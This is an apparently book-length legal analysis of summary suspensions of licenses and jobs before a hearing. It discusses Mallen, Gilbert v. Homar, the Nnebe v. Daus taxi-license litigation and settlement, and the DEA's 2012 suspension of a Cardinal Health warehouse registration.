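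The evidence is a better reason to distinguish the cases. Barchi disputed the finding behind his suspension, while Mallen could deny the charges but not that a grand jury had brought them, and the indictment was most of the basis for suspending him under section 1818(g). An agency that suspends someone on its own staff's disputed findings is closer to New York's position than the FDIC's, and should not assume that it can take 90 days.

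### Live testimony

The statute entitled Mallen to submit written materials and to argue his case orally, in person or through a lawyer. The FDIC could also let him call witnesses, and it left that decision to the hearing officer. O'Brien held that a suspended banker must be able to present live witnesses at some point. He thought this would also reassure customers in a small town, who were likely to know the bank's managers. He would accept a first hearing on paper if it was prompt and the banker could call witnesses after losing it.

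The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling mainly because Mallen had sued too early. His lawyer had said he wanted to present testimony but never told the hearing officer what the witnesses would say, and the officer never refused to hear them. According to affidavits filed in the district court, the officer was considering whether to hear them. Harrison told the justices such hearings usually included witnesses and cross-examination. Curtin said the FDIC had no facts to support this and that its regional counsel had written that Mallen would get the statutory minimum.

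Stevens held that there is no "inexorable requirement" of live testimony in every agency hearing. But he was willing to assume that it is essential in some section 1818(g) cases, including Mallen's. A banker could therefore still have a good claim if he explains what his witnesses would add and the hearing officer refuses to hear them.

The result also depends on what the hearing was about. Live testimony is most useful when two people give different accounts of the same event, as Montrym and the officer who arrested him did. The FDIC had to predict how depositors would react rather than decide whether Mallen had lied, and it could learn a good deal about their likely reaction from letters, deposit records and a lawyer's argument. The court in *Feinberg* had also found written evidence sufficient, but added that the banker had to be able to cross-examine any witnesses the agency called.

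### Section 1818(g) today

The current U.S. Code still gives the agency 30 days to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide, and still lets it choose whether to hear live testimony. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Termination of status as insured depository institution*, in a copy current through Public Law 119-99, list no change to section 1818(g) since 2006.

In 1989 Congress extended the suspension power to a wider group of people connected with a bank, whom the law calls "institution-affiliated parties", and deleted a reference to charges authorized by a federal prosecutor. In 1992 it added money-laundering offenses. Since 2006 an agency has been able to act if the person "posed, poses, or may pose" a threat to depositors at a bank where he worked when prosecutors charged him, even if he has since left. The suspension can cover every insured bank.

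The wording of section 1818(g) is broader than the reasoning in *Mallen*. The section applies to anyone who is the subject of an "information, indictment, or complaint", and a prosecutor can file an information without going to a grand jury. Stevens noted in 1988 that federal prosecutors needed an indictment for crimes this serious unless the defendant waived it, but many states let prosecutors bring felony charges without one. If no judge had reviewed such a charge, a banker suspended because of it could argue that no independent body had found probable cause and that the FDIC therefore lacked the assurance on which the Court relied.

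If the FDIC suspends a banker on its own accusations while it tries to remove him for misconduct, Congress gives him ten days to ask a federal court for a stay, but section 1818(g) gives an indicted banker no such right.

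## Gilbert v. Homar (1997): a campus police officer suspended without pay

Richard Homar was a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, a state university in Pennsylvania. In August 1992 state police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him, and the university suspended him without pay the same day. No grand jury had weighed the evidence against him, as one had in Mallen's case. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held unanimously that the university could suspend him before hearing his side. It did not decide whether the university then waited too long to hear it.

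A tenured public job, like a license in these cases, is property because the government can take it away only for cause. Writing for the Court, Justice Scalia cited *Love*, *Barchi* and *Mallen* as examples of when a hearing can wait. The Court had never decided whether due process covers discipline of public employees that is milder than dismissal, but Pennsylvania did not contest the point, so he assumed that it does. The question does not arise for license suspensions, because *Barchi* applied due process to a 15-day suspension.

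### From arrest to demotion

On the morning of August 26, 1992, Homar was visiting a friend's apartment when state police raided it. They charged him that day with possessing marijuana, possessing it with intent to deliver, and conspiracy to violate the drug laws, a felony. Gerald Levanowitz, the university's director of human resources, learned of the charges by midafternoon and suspended Homar immediately. Homar did not report for his 4 p.m. shift. The next day he phoned the campus police chief, told him about the arrest and asked if the university had suspended him.

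A state judge dismissed all the charges on September 1. According to the *Official Transcript Proceedings Before the Supreme Court of the United States* (1997), Homar's lawyer, James Fareri, said at oral argument that the judge had held a preliminary hearing and found too little evidence. Levanowitz learned of the dismissal on September 2 but kept the suspension in place while he investigated. On September 11 the state police gave him a report of an interview with Homar on the day of the arrest. According to the report, Homar had admitted knowing that his friend and another man dealt in large amounts of marijuana, and taking joints from one of them for his own use. Homar denied saying this.

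Homar's first chance to respond came on September 18, when he and a union representative met with Levanowitz and the police chief. Levanowitz told him that the police had supplied evidence "very serious in nature" but did not mention the alleged confession, so Homar could not answer it. Five days later Levanowitz demoted him to groundskeeper, citing the confession. The union then arranged for him to meet with the university's president, James Gilbert, on September 24. By then Homar had read the police report. Gilbert listened to his response and upheld the demotion.

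The demotion letter gave Homar back pay for the suspension, but only at a groundskeeper's rate. Levanowitz did not authorize back pay at the full police rate until February 16, 1993, almost six months after the suspension began, and there was some evidence that he did so under pressure from the union. Homar recovered all his wages for the suspension, but not his job as a police officer.

### The Third Circuit's rule about pay

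Much of the case concerned the Court's remark in *Loudermill* (1985) that an employer who thinks it dangerous to keep someone at work can avoid the problem "by suspending with pay". *Loudermill* held that a public employer must give a tenured employee a brief hearing before firing him and a fuller one afterward. The first hearing is only a check that the employer has reasonable grounds to act.

In *Homar v. Gilbert* (1996), two of the three judges on a panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, turned that remark into a rule. Judge Sarokin agreed that the arrest justified taking Homar off duty at once, without a hearing. But he saw no urgent reason for the university to stop Homar's pay, because taking an officer off duty protects the public whether or not he is still paid. Sarokin held that a public employer must always give an employee notice and some chance to be heard before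 suspending him without pay.

The trial judge thought Homar's loss was trivial because he got the money back. Sarokin rightly disagreed. When the university stopped Homar's pay, he did not know whether he would ever get it, and an employer should not be able to undo a violation by paying the money months later. Scalia mentioned the back pay in his opinion but did not rely on it.

Judge Samuel Alito, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented on the pay rule. He pointed out that an employer can usually suspend someone with pay without a hearing, even when there is no emergency, because the employee loses no property. So Sarokin's rule gave a university no extra power in a real emergency. This is a strong objection to an absolute rule, but it does not show that the university needed to stop Homar's pay before talking to him.

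### A short loss of pay

Scalia called the absolute rule "indefensible". He read the remark in *Loudermill* as describing just one way for an employer to avoid the problem. He then applied the *Mathews* test.

In weighing the private interest, Scalia considered how long the loss would last and whether it was final. Homar was temporarily suspended, while the employees in *Loudermill* had been fired. Scalia wrote that if a suspended employee gets a prompt hearing, the lost income is "relatively insubstantial" compared with dismissal, and the employee often keeps health and life insurance.

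According to Education Week (1997), the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had argued that Homar had a property interest in "an uninterrupted flow of income". Fareri, citing a study in one of the briefs, told the justices that about a third of American wage earners lived from paycheck to paycheck. One justice suggested that a man who could not manage two days without pay was "in the wrong job". Homar went 23 days without pay before anyone at the university asked for his account. Scalia's description of the loss as minor applies only to an employee who is heard quickly, and the Court never found that this happened for Homar.

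Scalia thought the university's interest in public confidence in its police was at least as important as New York's interest in honest horse racing. Homar argued that the university could have protected that confidence by suspending him with pay until a hearing. Scalia replied that the government need not give an employee charged with a felony "a paid leave at taxpayer expense", or hire a replacement while still paying him.

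The cost of this would depend on how long the paid leave lasted. Justice Stevens suggested at oral argument that a supervisor could call the employee and say "hey, Joe, what happened", so only a day or two of pay would be at stake. Ann Hubbard, who argued for the federal government in support of the university, agreed that this would usually not be much of a burden and said the federal government generally suspended its own employees with pay. When another justice asked why the employee should not win if the dispute was over a couple of days' pay, she said he might win.

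Justice Breyer worried that informal requirements grow in practice, until officials think they must hold a full hearing with lawyers before they can act. He also thought taxpayers would see the arrangement as a paid vacation. He admitted that he did not know whether informal requirements really grow this way, and Hubbard had found no evidence on it. Scalia's opinion does not discuss the one-day version. The cost argument is convincing against weeks of paid leave, but it is weak if all that is required is a phone call.

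The Court's concern about the expense of paying a suspended employee also does not carry over to licenses, because a regulator does not pay license holders and so saves no money by suspending them before a hearing. A license holder who wins later usually gets no back pay. Suspension without a prior hearing was therefore easier to justify in Homar than in most license cases, on both the private interest and the cost to the government. At oral argument, Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, said "it's different" when the government acts as a regulator and forces a private individual out of a private job.

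### Whether an arrest is enough

Scalia said the most important factor was the risk of error. Drawing on *Loudermill*, he reasoned that a hearing before a suspension would serve only to establish reasonable grounds for it, which the arrest and charges had already done. As with the indictment in *Mallen*, an "independent third party" had found probable cause, and the charges themselves were likely to alarm the public.

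The state police were independent of the university, which reduced the risk of an employer inventing or exaggerating an accusation against someone it disliked. But they were not independent of the investigation, since the same agency arrested Homar and filed the complaint. One justice imagined Homar telling his boss that nobody had obtained a warrant and no judicial officer had found probable cause. In Mallen's case, a grand jury had at least heard the prosecutor's evidence and could have declined to indict.

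Fareri mentioned this difference but did not press it. When asked whether the Court should treat an arrested employee differently from an indicted one, he said no, because he wanted a single rule that would protect both. With that answer he gave up what was probably his best fallback argument. Scalia conceded that an indictment is better evidence of guilt than an arrest and a charge, but said that for this purpose the arrest and charge "give reason enough".

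An arrest and a charge are probably about as reliable as the sworn police report in *Montrym*. The Court accepted that report because it thought the driver could get a hearing the same day. In *Mallen*, it accepted a wait of up to 90 days partly because of the indictment. *Mallen* also held that the risk of error affects how long an agency may wait, so an employer that relies on the police alone should have to hold its hearing sooner than the FDIC did. *Homar* is consistent with that, since Scalia did not say how long a wait the arrest and charges would justify.

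The argument about public alarm also has limits. It works for a police officer, whose authority depends on people trusting him to enforce the law, but Hubbard thought it would be harder to justify suspending a groundskeeper, the job the university gave Homar. Pennsylvania was relying in part on a governor's order that covered every state employee charged with a felony, and its lawyer, Gwendolyn Mosley, conceded that applying it to some of them might be unconstitutional. Scalia wrote of employees in "positions of great public trust and high public visibility". His opinion also relies on formal felony charges as well as an arrest, which leaves open whether an arrest alone would be enough. That later became a question for New York's taxi drivers.

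### Discretion and the right to argue first

The governor's order said the state should suspend an employee without pay "as soon as practicable" after a formal felony charge. Mosley told the justices that supervisors had no choice. If so, Scalia wrote, a prior hearing would have been pointless, because the only question would have been whether the police had charged Homar, which anyone could check. The Court had used similar reasoning about the Illinois point system in *Love*.

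Levanowitz had testified, however, that he used the order only as a guide. Fareri said that Pennsylvania had not raised the order until the case reached the Supreme Court. The lawyer for a federal employees' union added that the university's own rules promised employees a chance to be heard before a suspension. Scalia did not resolve this dispute and assumed that Levanowitz could have kept Homar on the job.

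Homar argued that he should then have had a chance to persuade Levanowitz to do so. *Loudermill* had accepted that argument for dismissals, because an employer is unlikely to change its mind after it has fired someone. Scalia thought suspensions were different, since the employee would have "ample opportunity to invoke discretion later". He added that a short delay helps the employee by giving officials time to find out more about the arrest. He also noted that the FDIC had had discretion in *Mallen* too, and the Court had not required it to hear from the banker first.

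*Mallen* supports this less than it seems to, because Mallen had dropped his claim to a prior hearing before his case reached the Court. The argument from delay is also weaker than Scalia suggests, because more time may help officials hold a better hearing but does not justify postponing a short conversation. The police chief spoke with Homar by phone the day after his arrest and could have asked him what had happened without delaying anything.

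Still, the ruling weakens an argument that *Love* had left open. Three justices in *Love* had stressed that the penalty was mandatory, which suggested that a license holder facing a discretionary penalty might have a right to be heard beforehand. After *Homar*, discretion alone does not create that right when the loss is temporary and someone outside the agency has found probable cause. A license holder facing revocation has a better claim, because revocation is closer to being fired.

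### After the judge dismissed the charges

The university's case for suspending Homar without first hearing from him depended on the criminal charges, which a judge dismissed after six days. Scalia wrote that after the dismissal "the risk of erroneous deprivation increased substantially". Mosley, the university's lawyer, had conceded at oral argument that a hearing might have had some value by then. Homar waited 17 more days for one. Neither lower court had considered whether that was too long, so the Supreme Court sent the question back.

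Homar stayed suspended for 17 days after the charges were dismissed, which fit poorly with Pennsylvania's theory of the case. Its lawyer, Mosley, had argued that the only issue was whether the police had charged Homar with a felony. If so, the suspension should have ended when the charges did, much as a banker's suspension under section 1818(g) ends with his criminal case unless he is convicted. One justice asked why the university had not simply reinstated him, and she replied that nobody had raised the issue in the lower courts. The university could instead argue that it cared about what Homar had done, whether or not it was a crime. That would explain why it kept investigating, but it would also mean that Homar had something to discuss from the first day of his suspension.

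In *Homar v. Gilbert* (1999), Chief Judge Vanaskie of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled that the university had acted promptly enough. He had also ruled for the university as the trial judge in 1995. He treated the delay as ending with the September 18 meeting, though Homar could not respond to the alleged confession until he met Gilbert on September 24.

| Counting from | Days to the September 18 meeting | Days to the September 24 meeting |
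|---|---|---|
| Suspension (August 26) | 23 | 29 |
| Dismissal of the charges (September 1) | 17 | 23 |
| Levanowitz learns of the dismissal (September 2) | 16 | 22 |

Vanaskie's best reason was that a campus police officer who knowingly associates with drug dealers may be unfit for the job even if he has committed no crime. The university therefore might still have had grounds to suspend Homar after the charges were dismissed, and it could keep investigating. Vanaskie also noted that Levanowitz had used the time to interview the state police, who said they had found marijuana in plain view near where Homar had been sitting. Homar had not objected to the delay.

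His comparisons with other cases are less persuasive. He observed that 23 days was far short of the 90 days in *Mallen*, but Mallen's indictment was pending throughout his suspension. He also cited a firefighter in Gary, Indiana, who had waited three months for a hearing after one suspension and six months after another, but independent medical examiners had already rejected the firefighter's claim that he was too disabled to work. The one independent review of the police's accusations against Homar had gone in Homar's favor.

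When the original ground for a suspension disappears, the employer needs another one and should be able to state it. Vanaskie's account includes no new evidence from between September 2, when Levanowitz learned of the dismissal, and September 11, when he met with the state police. For those nine days the university had no pending charge to rely on and had not yet seen the report it later used to demote Homar. It could have asked Homar for his account on September 2 while continuing its investigation. Vanaskie's ruling does not bind other courts, so an employee or license holder in the same position could still make this argument.

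It is also doubtful that the September 18 meeting should have counted. Vanaskie found in 1995 that it did not give Homar a meaningful chance to respond to the police report, and the Third Circuit agreed. By the time Homar could respond, on September 24, the university had ended the suspension by demoting him, and he testified that he was already working as a groundskeeper. Barchi, similarly, might not have received a hearing until after he had served his suspension. Still, an earlier meeting at which Homar could answer the report might not have saved his job, since Gilbert heard his answer and upheld the demotion.

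## Nnebe v. Daus: taxi drivers suspended when arrested

Between June 2003 and February 2020, New York City suspended taxi drivers' licenses because the drivers had been arrested. Bloomberg Law's *NYC to Pay $140 Million to Taxi Drivers for License Suspensions* (2025) puts the number of suspended drivers at more than 19,000. A driver who asked for a hearing could have one within ten days, much sooner than John Barchi was guaranteed one. But the official who made the final decision looked only at the criminal charge, and by 2019 no driver had won his license back at a hearing. That year the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the hearings violated due process.

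### A list of charges

A city ordinance allowed the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses drivers, to suspend a license before a hearing for good cause relating to "a direct and substantial threat to the public health or safety". As Hall (2011) explained in *Nnebe v. Daus*, the state kept every licensed driver's fingerprints on file and notified the Commission when police arrested a driver. The notification gave the charge but not the facts behind it. In practice, a Commission lawyer suspended the license if the charge was on a list of crimes, without considering the driver's traffic or criminal record or whether he had been working at the time.

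The list included all felonies and many misdemeanors. Assault is clearly relevant to whether someone should drive strangers around, but until November 2006 the list also included false advertising and giving unlawful gratuities. In *Love*, Justice Blackmun had praised Illinois for rules that let drivers know what would make them lose their licenses. The Commission's rule was just as mechanical, but drivers could not read the list until the Commission published it in 2014.

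The Second Circuit's *Nnebe v. Daus; Stallworth v. Joshi* (2019) describes several of the suspensions. Police arrested Jonathan Nnebe for third-degree assault on May 29, 2006, and released him with a ticket to appear in court. He had his hearing on June 8, and the Commission's Chair continued his suspension on July 3. Nnebe could not drive a cab for at least four months, until the court dismissed the criminal case because prosecutors did not pursue it. Eduardo Avenaut lost three months of work after an alleged dispute with his girlfriend, who later withdrew her accusation. Khairul Amin lost ten weeks. In 2017, three other drivers arrested for leaving the scene of an accident lost between 81 and 160 days each.

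### What happened at the hearings

Until November 2007, the Commission's own administrative law judges (officials who hold hearings for an agency) heard these cases. The Commission told them to decide whether the driver faced a criminal charge, whether the charge was still pending, and whether the crime had a "nexus", or connection, to public health or safety. They judged the connection from the definition of the crime alone. Most drivers did not know this. The judges encouraged them to argue whatever they liked, including that they were innocent or posed no threat, and then ignored those arguments.

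In hundreds of hearings, the judges recommended lifting three suspensions. Eric Gottlieb made all three recommendations in early 2006 because he thought the drivers' cases would very probably end without a criminal conviction. The deputy chief judge emailed him that one of them was "improper" and told him to call before mailing out another. Gottlieb apologized and promised not to do it again. He later testified that he had worried about being transferred back to the Commission's Long Island City office, which he called "a very depressing environment", and that he recommended suspension in every case after the email exchange.

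In November 2007 the city moved the hearings to a separate tribunal, the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH). Its judges asked the better question of whether the particular driver was a threat, and they recommended lifting six suspensions in a few dozen hearings. More drivers would have had hearings, but at a conference beforehand the judge typically told the driver that he had "little or no chance", and most drivers then gave up or postponed. The warning was accurate, because the Chair did not have to follow the judge's recommendation and still considered only the charge and its connection to safety.

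Instead, at least 75 percent of suspended drivers eventually got their licenses back through the criminal courts, because the charge was dismissed, prosecutors reduced it to an offense not on the list, or the case otherwise ended in the driver's favor. Evidence at trial suggested that the share could be as high as 90 percent if drunk-driving arrests were excluded. Once a case ended without a conviction, the Commission lifted the suspension automatically, whatever the reason.

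### No hearing before the suspension

Nnebe, other drivers and their union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, sued in 2006. They argued that the city had to hear a driver before suspending him, or else give him a better hearing afterward. In 2009, Judge Richard Sullivan of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for the city on both points.

In 2011 the Second Circuit agreed with the district judge that the city did not have to hold a hearing before suspending a driver. Judge Hall, writing for the panel, called the drivers' interest "enormous", since most of them depended on the job and many were the only earners in large families. The drivers argued that cab drivers almost never hurt passengers. Citing *Homar*, Hall thought that even if this was true, an arrest for a serious crime gave the city a strong reason to protect passengers in the short term.

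The *Mathews* test then depended on the risk of error, which Hall defined narrowly. A hearing before suspension could save a driver only the income he would otherwise lose between his arrest and the later hearing. This definition is reasonable if a wrongly suspended driver can win at the later hearing. If he cannot, the lack of an earlier hearing may cost him months of income. Hall recognized this and held that the city could skip the earlier hearing only "insofar as" the later one was adequate.

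The city's claim of urgency was also more believable than the government's in some earlier cases. The Commission suspended Amin and Avenaut three days after their arrests, whereas the FDIC waited almost seven weeks after Mallen's indictment.

Hall could not tell whether the later hearing was adequate, because the city's description of it did not match the evidence. At oral argument the city's lawyer said a driver could bring in the criminal complaint and argue that he posed no risk even if everything in it was true. But the city could not show how any driver might win that way, and one lawyer had stopped representing drivers at these hearings because he thought it wrong to charge for a proceeding whose result was "not in doubt". Hall sent the case back for Sullivan to find out what really happened at the hearings.

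### The argument that a charge is enough

Before holding a trial in January 2014, Sullivan asked the city to name anything besides the charge that the Chair could consider, and warned that the city would probably lose if it could not. The Commission's general counsel replied that the Commission was open to other factors and would prove it at trial. Two witnesses testified that the Chair looked at each driver's circumstances. Sullivan believed neither, because one remembered little and the other contradicted decisions she had written herself. He found that drivers could argue only that the crime, as defined by statute, had nothing to do with public safety, and that no driver had ever won with this argument.

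In 2016 Sullivan nevertheless ruled that the hearings were constitutional. He reasoned that due process gives a person the chance to contest only the facts that matter under the law in question. In 2003, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that people on Connecticut's public sex offender registry had no right to a hearing on whether they were still dangerous, because the law listed everyone convicted of certain sex offenses, dangerous or not. Sullivan thought the Commission's rule worked the same way. The issue at a hearing was whether "the charges underlying the Licensee's arrest, if true" showed a threat to the public, so the driver's own record was irrelevant.

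This was the strongest version of the city's case. It resembles the reasoning in *Love*, where Illinois had fixed the penalty in advance, so there would have been nothing to decide at a hearing. The city can also plausibly argue that if a conviction would justify revoking a driver's taxi license, a pending charge justifies suspending it.

### The Second Circuit's reply

Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the Second Circuit in 2019, accepted that an arrest was enough to start a suspension, but not to continue one for months without looking further. The Commission knows little about the driver or the alleged crime at first. It can know more by the time of the hearing, which is supposed to test whether the first impression was right.

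Lynch also read the rule differently, as requiring the hearing officer to decide whether the charges showed that "the continuation of the License" would pose a threat. A driver might have endangered someone once and still be safe to keep on the road, because the crime was unrelated to his work, was technical, or was the only mark on an otherwise clean record. The ordinance supported this reading, since it required good cause and a threat that was both direct and substantial. When the City Council passed the ordinance, it complained that some of the Commission's disciplinary rules were "onerous".

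Sullivan's reading of the rule is at least as natural as Lynch's, because the words "if true" seem to direct attention to the charge. Lynch's argument from the ordinance is better. An official can see from the penal code that assault is a serious crime, but not whether a particular driver is a direct and substantial threat.

The comparison with Connecticut's registry also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the wording of either law. People on the registry had been convicted, so a court had established the facts. The same was true of Love. In New York, a police officer could arrest a driver for a misdemeanor without a warrant and release him with a ticket, and the suspension would begin before any judge had reviewed the arrest. Hall had made this point in 2011 about cases in which federal agencies suspended their own employees over criminal charges. He added that cab drivers did not work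 for the city and that their alleged crimes might have had nothing to do with driving.

Lynch then applied the *Mathews* test to the later hearing. The drivers stood to lose their livelihoods for months, with no way to recover the income. The city had argued that a fuller hearing would be expensive and would interfere with prosecutions. But the Commission already let drivers present evidence about their records and the circumstances of their arrests, so considering that evidence would cost little or nothing, and the city had not tried to show otherwise.

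The ruling's reach is unclear. Lynch tied it to "this particular statutory regime", which suggests that the City Council could write an ordinance suspending every driver charged with certain crimes, regardless of dangerousness. But he also relied on *Krimstock v. Kelly* (2002), in which the Second Circuit had required a prompt hearing for drivers whose cars the police seized after arresting them. He concluded that a long loss of property violates due process when it rests on an arrest that no judge has reviewed, without further inquiry. A new ordinance might solve that problem for felonies, because New York requires a prompt hearing on probable cause or a grand jury in those cases, but it would not obviously do so for misdemeanors.

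### Guilt and innocence

The Second Circuit did not require the Commission to decide whether a driver was guilty. Both the 2011 and 2019 panels thought a preview of the criminal trial would go too far, and Hall noted that the city could not compel prosecutors, who work for separate offices, to take part. Lynch held that a hearing would be enough if it led to findings about the alleged conduct and considered the driver's history and character.

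This means a driver falsely accused of a vicious assault has to argue that he would be safe to drive even if he did it. He can point to a clean record and to the circumstances of the arrest, but he has to save his best argument, that the assault never happened, for the criminal court. The drivers complained that the rule presumed their guilt. Lynch rejected this because the charges were still pending and the Commission was judging risk, not punishing anyone. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't help a driver who has lost his income.

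### How many suspensions were mistakes?

Lynch relied heavily on the finding that at least 75 percent of drivers eventually got their licenses back, and concluded that the vast majority of suspensions were mistakes by the Commission's own standard. The figure is weaker evidence than his conclusion suggests, because a case can end when a witness does not appear or when the driver pleads guilty to something less serious, and neither outcome shows that he was safe to drive in the meantime. Lynch conceded in a footnote that some drivers got their licenses back because they were innocent, a question the new hearings would not consider.

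The statistic is more damaging as evidence of what the Commission believed. If the Commission had thought the alleged conduct made a driver dangerous, it would have had reason to ask what he had done even after the charges ended without a conviction, but it never did.

The hearings after the 2019 ruling are better evidence because the judges decided whether the driver was a threat. The last row of the table gives the first results, which Sullivan (2020) reported in *Nnebe v. Daus*.

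| Period | Hearings | Recommendations to lift the suspension | What the Chair did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission judges, before November 2007 | Hundreds | 3 | Never lifted a suspension |
| OATH judges, from November 2007 to the 2014 trial | A few dozen | 6 | Never lifted a suspension |
| OATH judges, after the July 2019 ruling | 19 | 14 | Followed the recommendation whenever the Chair ruled |

The change from none to 14 out of 19 is large, though 19 hearings are not many and drivers with weak cases may not have asked for one. The later numbers are similar. At least ten more drivers soon got their licenses back in the same way, and in Robinson (2025), *Cabbies Who Lost Licenses After Arrests Near $140 Million Settlement*, Daniel Ackman, one of the drivers' lawyers, says the success rate went from "zero to almost 85 percent".

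### New notices and a new rule

The Second Circuit also held that the Commission's letters to suspended drivers were inadequate because they never explained what would matter at the hearing. The Commission rewrote them to explain that the hearing is about danger, not guilt, and that a driver can present evidence about his arrest, driving record and standing in the community. The Commission's lawyers also began introducing the criminal complaint or arrest report at hearings. OATH's *BenchNOTES Newsletter* (2020) describes an early case under the new approach, in which a judge recommended on December 27, 2019, that a driver suspended after an off-duty arrest get his license back.

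A new rule took effect on January 8, 2021. It requires the Commission to prove that the driver is a threat and lists the kinds of evidence that count, including any connection between the alleged crime and his work. It also gives the judge 15 business days after the hearing to make a recommendation. If the judge recommends continuing the suspension, the Chair has 20 days to decide. If the judge recommends lifting it, the Chair must accept the recommendation within seven days or explain why she might reject it and give the driver ten days to respond. If the Chair misses her deadline, the suspension is lifted until she decides.

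The drivers asked Sullivan, who had since joined the Second Circuit but kept the case, to stop all arrest-based suspensions during the COVID-19 pandemic and to order further changes to the hearings. On December 31, 2020, Sullivan refused, except that he agreed the revised procedures still did not ensure a timely decision. Under the new rule's deadlines, a driver who asked for a hearing at once and lost could wait about seven weeks for the Chair's final answer. That is an improvement on waiting for a criminal case to end, but it is a long time to go without pay.

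### The $140 million settlement

The drivers still had to recover the income they had lost. In March 2022 Sullivan let the case proceed on behalf of every driver the Commission had suspended because of an arrest between June 28, 2003, and February 18, 2020. According to the Southern District of New York's *Notice of Pendency of Class Action*, each driver was entitled to at least one dollar. To get more, a driver had to show that he would have won his license back at a proper hearing. The Second Circuit had pointed out in 2019 that a driver who would have stayed suspended even after a proper hearing did not lose income because of the bad one.

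Trying thousands of these cases one by one would have taken years. In November 2023 Sullivan held a test trial with 20 drivers picked at random from those who had asked for individual hearings on damages. Ten took part, and the jury awarded damages to all of them. The other ten could recover only one dollar each. The two sides then entered mediation, and in March 2025 the city agreed to pay $140 million.

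The Southern District of New York's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* gives the maximum first payment for each driver, before lawyers' fees and expenses:

| Total time suspended | Maximum first payment |
|---|---|
| 25 days or fewer | $700 |
| 26 to 31 days | $750 |
| 32 to 60 days | $21,000 |
| 61 to 90 days | $24,000 |
| 91 to 120 days | $27,000 |
| 121 to 210 days | $30,000 |
| 211 to 390 days | $33,000 |
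| 391 days or more | $36,000 |

The jump at 32 days probably allows for the time a proper hearing and decision would have taken. Drivers who had not asked for an individual damages hearing get 37.5 percent of these amounts. Every claimant must affirm that he would have asked for a proper hearing and believes he would have won. If all 19,000 drivers claimed, the average would be a little over $7,000 before fees of up to 25 percent, so the larger payments depend on many drivers not claiming.

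Parichay Barman, one of the drivers in the 2017 lawsuit, hopes to collect almost $30,000. He had driven a taxi for nearly ten years when police arrested him after a minor collision at LaGuardia Airport. He was out of work for five months, and he borrowed from relatives and took out credit card loans. On August 13, 2025, Sullivan said he planned to approve the settlement. The head of the drivers' union told Robinson that some of the drivers had by then retired, left the country or died. The city will get back part of any money the drivers do not claim.

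## Cardinal Health: a company's drug license suspended at once

On February 2, 2012, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended the license of a Cardinal Health warehouse in Lakeland, Florida. The agency believed that the warehouse was sending far too much oxycodone, an addictive painkiller, to a few pharmacies. Cardinal, one of the largest drug wholesalers in the United States, had annual revenue of more than $102 billion, a compliance staff and 27 other licensed warehouses. Its lawyers were in federal court the next day, but the company's size made it harder to persuade a judge that the suspension would do it serious harm.

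### A chance to comply first

A federal agency that issues licenses must follow the Administrative Procedure Act as well as the Constitution. Under section 558(c) of the Act, as published on govinfo, the agency must normally give a license holder written notice of the problem and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements" before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the license.

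A license holder at a hearing tries to show that the agency is wrong, but section 558(c) may let him keep his license even if the agency is right, provided he fixes the problem in time. He gets this opportunity before the agency opens a case against him.

An agency can skip this warning if the violation was willful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The first exception denies a second chance to people who broke the rules on purpose, even if nobody is in danger. The second could apply broadly, since most agencies believe they act in the public interest. Unlike New York's section 401(3), section 558(c) does not require the agency to include an emergency finding in its order. The exceptions remove only the warning, so the agency still owes the license holder whatever hearing due process requires.

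Agencies often repeat section 558(c) in their own rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies it to license changes as well as suspensions. As an example of the safety exception, one federal regulation lets an administrator summarily suspend licensed inspectors, technicians and samplers, but the administrator must tell them why and offer a hearing before the suspension becomes final.

### The DEA's emergency power

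Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs need a DEA license, which the agency calls a registration. Distributors must guard against diversion, the movement of legal drugs into the illegal market. They must also detect and report suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones.

Before revoking a registration, the DEA normally sends the company an order to show cause, which summarizes the accusations and offers a hearing. Section 824(d) of the drug laws also lets the agency suspend the registration at the same time if it finds "an imminent danger to the public health or safety". This test is narrower than the exception in section 558(c) because a general public interest is not enough.

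The suspension can last a long time, however. Under the U.S. Code, it continues until the proceedings end, "including judicial review thereof", unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it. A suspended company can ask for an early hearing, and the DEA's rules require it to set a date "as early as reasonably possible", but that requirement doesn't cover when the DEA must decide the case.

### Four pharmacies in Florida

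The DEA had already suspended the licenses of three Cardinal warehouses, including Lakeland, in late 2007. It said Lakeland had shipped more than eight million doses of hydrocodone, another opioid, to customers that Cardinal knew or should have known were diverting them. The suspensions lasted about ten months. Cardinal paid a $34 million fine and in September 2008 signed an agreement to maintain a program against diversion. In effect, it had already been given the kind of second chance that section 558(c) describes.

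According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012), Lakeland's four biggest retail customers for oxycodone were two pharmacies, CareMed and Gulf Coast, and two CVS stores in Sanford, Florida. Lakeland sold them 10.9 million doses in 2010 and 2011. Each of the four received between 58,223 and 137,994 doses a month, compared with an average of 5,347 for Lakeland's other Florida retail pharmacies.

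Cardinal stopped supplying CareMed in September 2011 and Gulf Coast in early October. On October 18 the DEA inspected all four pharmacies under warrants, and CareMed and Gulf Coast gave up their registrations. The DEA inspected Lakeland on October 26 and demanded more records on November 8. Cardinal then lowered its limits on oxycodone sales to the CVS stores. The DEA suspended Lakeland's registration 99 days after inspecting it.

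### The restraining order

Cardinal received the order on February 3 and stopped all sales of controlled drugs from its warehouses to the two CVS stores. The same day it asked Judge Reggie Walton for a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action for a short time while a court considers the case. Walton granted the request at a hearing that the government's lawyers did not attend. His order blocked the suspension a day after the DEA had imposed it without hearing from Cardinal.

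Cardinal then asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the suspension blocked until the DEA finished its own proceedings. On February 13 Walton concluded that he could not yet decide. Courts normally review an agency's action based on the information the agency had when it acted, but the DEA had not produced that record. Both sides had submitted sworn statements instead, which Walton set aside. He told the DEA to compile the record and explain its decision more fully.

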